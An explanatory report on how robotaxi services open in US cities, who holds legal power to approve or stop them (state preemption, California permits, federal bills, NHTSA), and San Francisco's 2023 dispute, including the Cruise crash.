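# Local approval of robotaxis in US cities, and what the rollout has done to public trust

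## What is a robotaxi, and how does a service open in a new city?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and uses software to drive, with no human driver on board. Riders summon one with a phone app. *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide for city staff from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), uses the word only for fleets that companies run for hire, not for privately owned cars or driverless public transit. Several companies now offer these rides in the United States, expanding city by city. States differ on whether a city may refuse a service, so each opening can raise the same dispute over whether the company should have to wait for the city's agreement.

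### What makes a car driverless

A robotaxi is a type of autonomous vehicle (AV), a vehicle whose software does all the driving within set conditions. A company designs its service for particular streets, hours and weather, and a regulator may narrow these further. Together, these limits are called the service's operating area.

A car with driver assistance can look like a robotaxi from the sidewalk. Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance on a highway, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over at once when the software makes a mistake. SAE International, an engineering body whose automation scale regulators commonly use, classifies these systems as Level 2 and robotaxis as Level 4. Nobody in a Level 4 car needs to pay attention, so the software has to bring the car to a safe stop when it encounters something it cannot handle.

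Many AVs on public roads still have a human monitor, a trained person in the car who can take over the driving. Companies also call this person a "safety driver" or "safety operator". A car with a monitor is not yet a robotaxi, even if the passenger pays. Company announcements can obscure this difference. When Tesla said in December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

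People stay involved even when the car has no driver. In remote assistance, which is routine, staff elsewhere advise a car that is stuck or unsure, for instance on how to get around an obstruction. The software still controls the steering and brakes, unlike in remote driving, where a person steers the car over a data link. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which draws on data from the state's regulator, reports that Waymo, the largest US operator, had 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides.

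Remote advice does not always get a robotaxi moving. A robotaxi has stalled when it stops in the road and needs help or time to move, and one stall can hold up traffic on a whole street. Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections during a large power outage in San Francisco in 2025, according to Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*. Some robotaxis have no steering wheel for a firefighter to use, and NACTO suggests that the best way to move them in an emergency may be to push them aside with a large vehicle.

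### From the first map to the airport

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, follows roughly the same steps in each city. Employees first drive sensor-equipped cars through the streets to record lanes, curbs, signals and signs for a detailed map. Then the software drives while a human monitor sits behind the wheel. Later the cars run without a monitor, and for a while only employees ride. Waymo announced that step for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa on July 8, 2026.

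Waymo next admits selected members of the public, who register in the app and are let in gradually. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa by the time those cities opened at the start of September. After this stage, Waymo lets anyone download the app and hail a car.

The selected-riders stage varies widely in length. Services in Dallas and Houston carried their first public riders in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. In Nashville, driverless testing began in February, the first riders followed in April, and the service fully opened on June 25. In San Diego and Tampa, the stage lasted about six weeks and ended on October 14. This stage can also include many riders. Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 in Dallas before it called the service open to all.

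The whole process, starting from the first map, can take "just a matter of months", according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, a digest of a Bloomberg story, but it is much slower where a city or state has no rules on robotaxis. Waymo allows more time abroad, and in the fall of 2026 it announced a target of 2028 for its first riders in Toronto.

A public opening usually covers only part of a metropolitan area. In Las Vegas, the first service area was 24 square miles. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five places where it already ran, extending its Los Angeles service down the coast to Torrance and its San Diego service north to La Jolla. Freeways and airports tend to come late, and each gets its own round of testing, but the order varies. Las Vegas riders could go to the airport on October 21, while the company was still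 admitting people gradually.

Freeway service is also the step that has been reversed. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, then resumed at the end of July. In November its cars drove into closed lanes, and one tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then withdrew from freeways nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eleven closed-lane incidents in the company's recall documents for October 1 to November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Its cars could still use city streets throughout, so a service can lose part of its operating area without shutting down.

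A company may need permits at several of these stages. Mapping with a person at the wheel is ordinary driving and generally requires none. Once the software takes over, a state may require a testing permit, which lets the company drive AVs on public roads without running a commercial service. The state may require another permit before the monitor leaves the car, and a deployment permit before the company offers driverless rides to the public. Some states require all of these permits, while others require much less.

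A company may also need approval to expand its service. In mid-August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego and Sacramento and across more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego about two weeks later. Airports control their own curbs, so a company also has to agree with each airport on where its cars will pick people up.

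Robotaxis with unusual designs also need federal approval. Amazon's Zoox builds one with no steering wheel, and the company could not charge for rides until it had a federal exemption. It received the exemption in July 2026, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

### Why companies go city by city

A robotaxi company cannot simply send its Phoenix fleet to Boston, even though a person with an Arizona license can drive there the next day. Besides needing a map of the new city, the company has to prepare for its weather. When Waymo opened in Nashville, it said it had prepared for fast-changing weather, among other things, and earlier in 2026 it had to issue a recall over flooding.

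Robotaxis stop at the curb dozens of times a day, so differences between streets affect how they operate. Tempe, next to Phoenix, has buses, light rail, a streetcar and 25 miles of bike lanes. It has rules for where robotaxis may stop along about five and a half miles of downtown curb, and uses geofencing, or virtual boundaries, to limit pickups and drop-offs to certain places. The city's transport director, Eric Iwersen, told Planning Magazine that on multi-lane streets "we have to isolate where those loading zones can be".

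A fleet also needs somewhere to park, clean and charge its cars. NACTO warns that depots can put traffic on local streets and make noise overnight, so a company may deal with a city's zoning staff well before it carries a passenger. A depot's location also affects how far cars travel empty. Waymo's California cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of their miles in the third quarter of 2026, though Hubbard thinks the fleet growing faster than demand, or Waymo preparing cars for new territory, may explain part of that.

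Police officers and firefighters also have to learn to deal with the cars. In Austin, Waymo held sessions at fire and police stations where crews could examine a parked vehicle. This is manageable with one company, but NACTO expects it to become overwhelming once several fleets, each with its own emergency procedures, share a city.

Rules can determine which companies are able to enter a market. One New Jersey bill would require AVs to have cameras plus at least two other sensors. According to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, that would effectively shut out Tesla, which relies on cameras alone.

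### The industry at the end of 2026

Waymo is far ahead. On October 30, 2026, it was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its current markets are the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Denver, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Nashville, Atlanta, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Its fleet had 4,488 cars, according to the November recall documents. In October, the company reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The 2026 target looks well out of reach.

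Ridership is harder to know precisely, because Waymo tends to announce round numbers as it passes them. In February it gave about 400,000 paid rides a week in six cities, according to Claims Journal (2026). In March it announced 500,000 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 500,000" in September. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) set a goal of a million a week by the end of 2026.

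The regulator's data for California are firmer, with 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. With a national total a little above half a million a week, that would mean about two of every three Waymo rides took place in California. Most of the cities in other states have small fleets. Waymo does not publish ride numbers by city, but Bloomberg has estimated them, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced the estimates on September 1.

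| Metropolitan area | Estimated Waymo cars | Approximate service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | 60 |
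| Denver | dozens | 60 |

These figures are rough. Planning Magazine reports more than 700 cars in Phoenix. But fleet sizes vary so widely that large differences would remain even with errors of that size. A city may at first be deciding about a few dozen cars, with no guarantee that the fleet will stay that small.

Tesla is second to Waymo, which was driving about seven times as many miles a week nationally in late October, according to Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, although Tesla had been ahead in Austin for one week. Tesla's Austin cars appeared to be running without human monitors by August, according to Bonk (2026), *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. At the start of December, its Cybercab, a two-door model with no steering wheel or pedals, was operating only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on December 10.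 Tesla also uses its ordinary Model Y.

Tesla's fleet size depends on whether one counts the cars registered with the state or the cars riders have logged. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the state list had 1,107 Cybercabs in late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) gives a tally of just 34 Tesla cars in Houston in October.

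According to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026), Zoox said it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas in the second week of August 2026. It added airport trips there in early September. Its San Francisco rides were still free that month, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*, so strictly speaking those cars were not yet robotaxis. Zoox was also starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego.

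### What it means to wait for local approval

A local approval requirement is a rule that a service may not start until the city or its council has agreed. A local veto is a city's power to refuse a service altogether, even if the state has approved it. The two usually occur together, but a law could create an approval requirement without a veto by obliging the city to approve any company that meets a list of conditions.

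Being consulted gives a city less power than either of these. Austin cannot refuse a robotaxi service, but its staff have documented 296 AV incidents since 2023 on a public dashboard. When something goes wrong, they send the company the time and place and keep following up until the fix works. Lewis Leff, who runs this work, told Planning Magazine that "we do expect the software to be changed". The city cannot make such changes a condition of entry because Texas is among the states with preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject.

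Cities also have ordinary traffic powers. They can close streets for parades, set curb rules and, where the law allows, ticket or tow a robotaxi that blocks a bike lane. These powers apply to one street or one vehicle at a time, after the cars have arrived, so a city can't use them to keep a fleet out.

A city that did have to approve a service would probably look at its injury crash rate, which is the number of crashes with at least one reported injury per million miles driven. Waymo says its rate is 82 percent below that of human drivers in five of its areas. The city would also want to know about stalls, because a stalled robotaxi can block a fire engine without injuring anyone.

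The effect of a local consent rule depends on which step it covers. If a city's consent is needed only for paid rides, driverless cars may have been on its streets for months before the council votes. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans were drafting ordinances in 2026 with test cars already on their roads, according to Axios. If consent is needed for testing, the council has to decide before it has any local record to judge. It is also unclear whether a council that agrees to a few dozen cars on 24 square miles has agreed to several hundred, or to freeway driving.

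## Who has the legal power to stop a robotaxi service?

In most places where robotaxis carry passengers today, a state agency, rather than the city, has the power to stop the service. In 2026, Congress considered a bill that would take some of that power from the states. The rules differ so much because lawmakers are fitting robotaxis into a division of powers designed for cars with human drivers.

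### A driver that is part of the car

According to Axios, the federal government has traditionally set safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and local governments regulate the use of roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal standards and can order recalls, but it does not approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and NHTSA investigates if it has doubts.

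Under this split, the federal government handled bad brakes and states handled bad drivers. A robotaxi's driver is software that comes with the car, so both levels of government can act on the same mistake. Waymo's closed-lane incidents in the fall of 2026 led to a recall, the federal remedy for a defective vehicle, and to California's freeway ban, which resembles a state restricting a person's license.

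Federal officials are also moving toward areas that states regulate. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how AVs behave on the road, which goes beyond regulating how manufacturers build them.

Traffic law also had a gap for cars without drivers. A news investigation quoted on Public.Law's *Automated Motor Vehicle Operation* found that police in California could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, because the law required them to give the ticket to a driver. California has since created a notice that police can issue to the company instead. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, the software "is the operator of the vehicle" whenever it is engaged, and the ticket goes to the company that holds the state's authorization.

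### States that bar cities from regulating

Texas has barred its cities from regulating AVs since 2017. A city "may not impose a franchise or other regulation related to the operation" of one, and the 2025 law kept those words. Texas cities therefore can't use franchises to control robotaxi companies, as some cities did with taxi companies.

The 2017 law did not require a state permit either. Now a company needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it can carry passengers commercially without a human driver. It has to state in writing that its cars can obey traffic law, meet federal standards and come to a safe stop if the software fails, and that they have recording devices, registration and insurance. It also has to give the state's public safety department a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. If the application is complete, the Department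 of Motor Vehicles "shall approve" it. The law does not require a driving test, and the authorization never expires.

Stopping a service in Texas is harder than starting one. The department must first determine that a vehicle is unsafe and that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It then sends the company its evidence and allows a reasonable period to fix the problem. The department can suspend or restrict the authorization only if the company fails to fix it. The company can then demand a hearing, and if none takes place within 60 days of the department's final determination, the authorization is automatically reinstated.

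The department can immediately suspend a company for failing to keep its paperwork up to date. But this law doesn't let it suspend a company for repeatedly blocking traffic if the blockages don't put anyone at risk of serious injury.

Tennessee's ban on local regulation is at least as broad. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Prohibited regulation by political subdivision* (2026), no city may "by ordinance, resolution, or any other means prohibit or regulate" the use of an AV that complies with state law. The state sets few conditions itself. According to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Operation Authorization*, a car with no driver must meet federal safety standards, be able to reach a reasonably safe state if its system fails, and be registered with the state as an AV, but the listed conditions don't include a permit for carrying passengers.

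Small differences in the wording of state law change what a city can do. The South Dakota Legislature's *Controlling authority* (2024) rules out local "taxes, fees, or other requirements specific to the operation" of AVs, so a city there could not charge robotaxis by the mile. The Kentucky Legislature's *Limitation on regulatory authority of other public agencies regarding fully autonomous vehicles* forbids rules that treat AVs differently from other vehicles, so a city there has more room to regulate every car on a street than to regulate robotaxis alone.

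### How ride-hailing became the model

States had already used this kind of preemption for Uber and Lyft. As the two companies spread in the 2010s, some cities tried to make them provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles or pay fees toward accessible transportation. According to Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*, the companies lobbied state legislatures to remove local authority over the subject, and many did. Ohio and Georgia passed such laws in 2015, and Florida did in 2017.

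The best-known of these fights was in Austin. In May 2016, the city's voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint background checks for ride-hailing drivers, and Uber and Lyft left the city. A year later, the Texas legislature replaced local ride-hailing rules with a state law. In the same session, it passed its first law on autonomous vehicles.

The AV laws also resemble the ride-hailing laws in their wording. Florida's ride-hailing law made the companies "governed exclusively by state law", and the Texas AV law of the same year made AVs "governed exclusively by this subchapter". LegalFix's *Subchapter and Department Govern Exclusively* (2019) reproduces the Texas text. A 2026 Missouri bill, HB 2069, repeated most of South Dakota's ban almost word for word, including its protection for "on-demand autonomous vehicle networks". That phrase closely follows "transportation network company", the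 legal term for Uber and Lyft.

Legislators can also start from a model bill, the *Driving Automation System Uniformity Act*, published by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together state legislators and companies. The bill would allow "only the State" to regulate the operation of these vehicles and would override existing local laws.

Wheelchair Travel, which campaigns for disabled travelers, says lobbyists typically wrote the ride-hailing laws. The laws' shared wording suggests that legislatures borrowed from one another, but it can't prove that lobbyists wrote them.

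Georgia's autonomous vehicle law rules out regulations that "limit the authority to operate such vehicles or systems", and it does not itself require wheelchair access. Waymo opened in Atlanta without a wheelchair-accessible option, although it offers accessible vans with human drivers in San Francisco.

Cities had licensed taxis for decades before Uber arrived, so states that preempted local ride-hailing rules were taking away a power cities already used. By contrast, hardly any city had tried to regulate driverless cars when Texas passed its AV law in 2017, so legislators there removed the power before anyone knew how cities would use it.

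### What a preempted city can still do

A city that cannot regulate AVs keeps its ordinary powers over traffic, curbs and land use. Some preemption laws protect these powers explicitly. Tennessee's preemption law covers only an AV that "otherwise complies with all laws of the political subdivision", so local parking and traffic ordinances still apply.

Closing a street can keep robotaxis off it even in a state with strong preemption, though someone may have to enforce the closure in person. A photograph in NACTO's *Getting Started* shows four officers in Atlanta surrounding a robotaxi that was about to enter a street closed for a public event.

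Control over land use probably gives a city more bargaining power. Most robotaxis are electric, and a fleet can't grow without places to charge. NACTO advises cities to use their approval of charging sites to obtain performance data, which a city often has no other way to demand if state law preempts local regulation of robotaxis.

California gives Santa Monica no vote on whether Waymo may operate, but the city has used its local powers against two Waymo charging lots that were already open. Neighbors complained about the beeping of reversing cars at night, and in late 2025 the city ordered the company to stop using the lots overnight. The dispute went to court. A win would give the city control over the lots but not the service, because the cars could charge in neighboring Los Angeles and still pick people up in Santa Monica.

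A city that owns its airport controls the terms for pickups there, but a state can take away that power too. According to Wheelchair Travel, Florida's ride-hailing law prohibits airport authorities, cities and counties from taxing Uber and Lyft or setting operating standards for them.

### States where agencies issue the permits

Cities in California can't make the decision either, but the state's agencies have far more discretion than the one in Texas. Under California's Vehicle Code, AVs can't operate on public roads until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved the manufacturer's application. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a human monitor, testing without one, and deployment.

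The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry the public in robotaxis and charge a fare. The company also needs permits from the state's DMV to sell driverless rides, so either agency can stop the business. If the DMV suspends its permits, the driverless cars have to leave the road, but if only the commission withdraws permission, the company could keep testing them without paying passengers.

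Cities can send the commission their objections but have no vote. The state can also tighten its conditions as problems appear. In April 2026, California updated its rules on data reporting and on how companies work with emergency crews, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

When an agency has to exercise judgment, opponents can also challenge that judgment in court. Eno reports that the Teamsters union sued the DMV in the summer over the part of the April update that opened California's roads to autonomous trucks. The union alleges that the department did not properly analyze the economic and human costs. In Texas, where the department must approve any complete application, opponents would have much less to challenge in a similar lawsuit.

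### Places that still require a person or a local permit

New York's traffic law requires a driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel. The state has made an exception for AV tests, but only with a licensed person in the driver's seat. New York City requires its own testing permit in addition to the state's. A robotaxi company would therefore need a change in state law before the city's permission could be enough.

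Washington, DC, also requires a driver in the car. Because DC is not part of a state, its council passes the laws that a state legislature would pass elsewhere, subject to review by Congress. The council can keep robotaxis out by leaving the current law unchanged, as it has done so far.

Councilmember Charles Allen tried to change the law in 2026. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) analyzes the revised version of his bill, which would have let companies apply for permits, with a limit of 200 cars per company and 800 across the city. The bill would also have let the District's transportation department order a company to stop immediately, without the warning period that Texas requires, if its cars posed an imminent threat to public safety.

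If the department missed its own deadline for deciding on a driverless testing permit or a commercial application, the bill would also have treated the application as approved, so inaction would no longer have worked as a refusal. Allen unveiled this version on November 10, and the council's transportation committee voted it down two days later (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

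### States with no clear law, and the bills that failed

Minnesota has no statute that clearly permits or forbids robotaxi services. A company can argue that it may operate because the law does not prohibit it, while a city can argue that its ordinary authority over streets and vehicles for hire lets it require a permit. Minneapolis is drafting an ordinance based on that authority, but the legislature could override it in any later session.

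Legislators in several states tried and failed to settle such questions in 2026. By July, autonomous vehicle bills had died in states including Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois, according to Axios. It credits union leaders, who worry about drivers' jobs, with defeating many of these efforts.

How a bill's defeat affects a city's power depends on what the bill contained. Missouri's HB 2069, which passed one chamber 96 to 48 before it failed, would have stopped St. Louis and every other city in the state from prohibiting AVs, taxing them or setting performance standards for them. Its defeat preserved whatever powers those cities already had. The defeat of Allen's bill left DC's driver requirement in force.

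Malevska (2026) reported in October, in *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated into public*, that Illinois lawmakers could revisit a bill to test AVs and explore their role in public transit. In a guide written early in the year, NACTO predicted that Illinois and Washington would eventually create permit systems that give cities some regulatory authority. Neither state had created one by the summer.

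### What Congress could take away

The main federal proposal is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on February 5. It would require a manufacturer to write a safety case, a document giving arguments and evidence that its driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Once the manufacturer has a safety case, no state or city could keep a law that "prohibits in whole or in part a manufacturer from" making the vehicle, selling it, or introducing it into interstate commerce.

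How far the clause would reach is open to argument. Eno reads it as overriding state and local bans on deployment, and the law firm Sidley, in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, reads it as preventing states and cities from restricting the vehicles. The text itself is narrower, because it covers making and selling AVs, while a local veto would cover running a taxi service with them. But a company that puts its own cars into service might argue that it is introducing them into interstate commerce, and that a city's refusal prohibits this "in part".

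The bill also lists powers that states and cities would keep, including traffic laws, vehicle registration and congestion management. A replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), adds authority over the operation of vehicles as long as it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. If that became law, a council that rejected a robotaxi company because of traffic would have a stronger legal case than one that did so because it thought the cars drove badly. Courts would have to decide how to separate the two reasons.

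Both versions of the bill would also stop states and cities from requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes to them. Manufacturers would instead report to a federal database, which state and local transportation agencies could access under confidentiality rules. The ban would cover only crashes that meet the bill's definition, such as those involving a death, a hospital trip or a deployed airbag. A city could therefore still ask for records of stalls if its state allowed it.

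Critics say the safety case is too weak a safeguard to justify overriding the states. A manufacturer would have to show it to the federal government only if asked. In testimony to a House committee on an earlier draft, Brooks (2026) warned that companies could start commercial service without telling the public and before federal officials had done even a basic safety check.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the bill 12–11 on February 10. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted no, although she expected the two parties to agree on a bill eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

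That agreement had not come by June. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the same committee had approved a separate vehicle-safety bill without major AV provisions. Another House committee had voted 62–2 for a transportation bill with a federal framework for autonomous trucks, which does not cover robotaxis. Late in the summer, Eno judged a law on passenger AVs unlikely in the current session. If Congress does not pass the SELF DRIVE Act before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

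### What NHTSA can do already

NHTSA can keep some robotaxis off the road without any new law, because its existing standards were written for cars with controls for a human driver. Zoox's car has no steering wheel, so the company needed an exemption. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted one that lasts two years and comes with closer federal oversight. The exemption covers the vehicle but does not allow Zoox to run a service in any particular state. In California, the company also needs the Public Utilities Commission's approval before it can charge for driverless rides.

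Tesla put its Cybercab, which also has no wheel or pedals, on the streets of Austin without going through the exemption process. In September, Bode (2026) reported in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* that NHTSA had opened an investigation. Texas law requires a driverless car's automated system to comply with federal safety standards, so a federal finding against Tesla could also put its position with the state in doubt. Austin would still have no power to act on the finding.

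NHTSA is loosening the standards that make these exemptions necessary. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. If more changes like this go through, fewer companies will need an exemption, and the agency will have fewer chances to set conditions before an unusual vehicle enters service.

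NHTSA also wants common rules for how well the software drives. On the day it granted the Zoox exemption, it announced a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE to develop performance standards. NHTSA said the project is meant to inform "a single national standard for AV safety" and end the patchwork of state rules. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, responded that the project should not replace binding federal rules.

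Under existing law, a binding federal vehicle standard overrides a different state standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. An industry consortium's standards cannot do this, and Eno expects that overriding the states would take an act of Congress. The project is due to run until 2029.

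## What happened in California, where the state approves and cities can only object?

San Francisco opposed a full robotaxi service in 2023, and the state approved it anyway. Driverless cars had already been on the city's streets for more than a year, so city officials could cite specific incidents. San Diego had a similar dispute with the state in 2026. Both cities put their warnings in writing before the state decided, so readers can check them against later events.

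### San Francisco's protest

At the start of 2023, two companies, Cruise and Waymo, were running driverless cars in San Francisco. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, could charge for driverless rides at night in part of the city. Waymo could carry passengers without a driver but could not charge them. Both wanted the California Public Utilities Commission to let them sell driverless rides across the city at any hour. Waymo had filed its request on December 12, 2022, according to a letter from a commission manager, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026).

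The city's transportation agencies protested in January 2023. They had counted 92 unplanned stops by Cruise cars between late May and the end of December 2022, using reports from 911 calls, transit staff and social media. About 88 percent of these were on streets with bus or rail service. The real number was probably higher, because companies did not have to report most stalls that ended without a collision. The agencies also described cars driving into fire scenes. In one case, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to stop it from running over their hoses.

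The agencies wanted the commission to let the services grow in steps rather than ban them, and to collect data on stalls along the way. They argued that the public would trust the cars more if the expansion was gradual.

The fire department objected too. At a meeting with the commissioners on August 7, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," and reported that her department had logged 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its crews so far that year.

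### The August 2023 vote

On August 10, after more than six hours of public comment, the commission approved both requests by 3 votes to 1.

The majority's legal argument depended on the division of responsibility between the DMV, which judges the driving, and the commission, which judges the passenger service. The commission checks that the company has its DMV permit, insurance, and a plan for keeping riders safe, including how they can reach the company during a ride and what happens if someone outside threatens the car. Waymo and Cruise had met those conditions. The commission treated objections about blocked streets and fire crews as disagreements with its policy, and a protest against a single company's filing cannot reopen that policy.

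Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. But he believed the technology could make roads safer, and he expected the companies and emergency crews to work out their problems together.

Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma voted no. She argued that the commission knew too little about how the cars were interfering with emergency crews, and that the companies should explain the interference before the commission decided. No robotaxi had yet caused a death by delaying a fire engine, but she did not think that was a reason to discount the problem.

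Shiroma had the stronger argument about evidence, since even Reynolds agreed that important data were missing. The majority had a stronger case under the rules as written, because none of the conditions the commission set in 2020 required a company to show that its cars would stay out of a fire crew's way.

The night after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood, and the company blamed a wireless network overloaded by a music festival. On August 17, a fire truck on an emergency call collided with a Cruise robotaxi that had a passenger inside. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. San Francisco's city attorney had asked the commission to pause its approvals, but the commission left them in force.

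### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing against the light at Fifth and Market streets in downtown San Francisco. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi, and its driver fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her at roughly 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over and clear the lane, as it was programmed to do after that kind of crash. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching almost 8 miles per hour, before it stopped again on top of her. She survived with serious injuries. These details come from an inquiry that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, and published in January 2024.

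The inquiry found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with the DMV on October 3. In that day's meetings with regulators, Cruise staff tried to play video of the crash but never told them that the car had dragged the woman, because they had decided to rely on the video to show it. The inquiry blamed poor internet connections for some of what officials missed. It also blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators.

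The DMV said the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

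The commission fined Cruise $112,500 in 2024 for misleading it about the crash. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's written crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine in a deal that deferred prosecution. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never reopened its driverless service in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

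San Francisco had not predicted this type of crash, in which the danger came from a car that started moving again. Its protests were mostly about cars that stopped in the wrong place. A staged expansion would have made such a crash less likely by putting fewer Cruise cars on the street, but each of those cars would still have had the same faulty response.

The city would also have had trouble investigating the crash on its own. Cruise briefed the mayor's office on October 3 too, again without mentioning the dragging. Even with the power to suspend the service, the city would have needed the video that the DMV was missing.

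### A lawsuit and a bill for local control

San Francisco asked the commission to reconsider its approval of Waymo. In November 2023, the commission amended the wording of its resolution but refused to reopen the decision. The city sued in December, asking a state court to review the approval. Cruise had already lost its permits, so the case was in practice about Waymo, whose cars had caused fewer of the problems the city had documented.

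The suit did not undo the approval. Waymo kept operating throughout, and Huneycutt's 2026 letter still dates the company's permission to sell driverless rides to the 2023 resolution.

Cities also tried to change the law, with support from the Teamsters union. In 2024, state senator Dave Cortese of San Jose introduced SB 915, which would have let cities run their own permit programs for robotaxis and limit fleet size and hours. Robotaxi companies and business groups argued that a metropolitan area with dozens of cities would end up with dozens of sets of rules, and that a single trip could fall under several of them. The bill passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly's transportation committee, and Cortese withdrew it that summer.

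The commission had already accepted much the same argument when it declined to give cities a veto in its rules for paid service. Waymo cited that decision in 2026 when San Diego raised the subject again. The objection about conflicting rulebooks is stronger against a bill that lets every city design its own permit than against the steps San Francisco had asked for in 2023, since the commission itself could have set a fleet limit and reporting rules for that city.

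The legislature did pass a narrower law in 2024, AB 1777, that lets emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area.

### Waymo's growth

With Cruise gone, Waymo expanded across the state. For each expansion, the DMV first approved the new territory, and the commission then reviewed the passenger safety plan. The dates in Huneycutt's letter show how long each commission review took.

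| Territory | Filed with the commission | Approved | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 34 weeks |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 6 weeks |
| More of the Peninsula and San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 8 weeks |
| More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 28 weeks |

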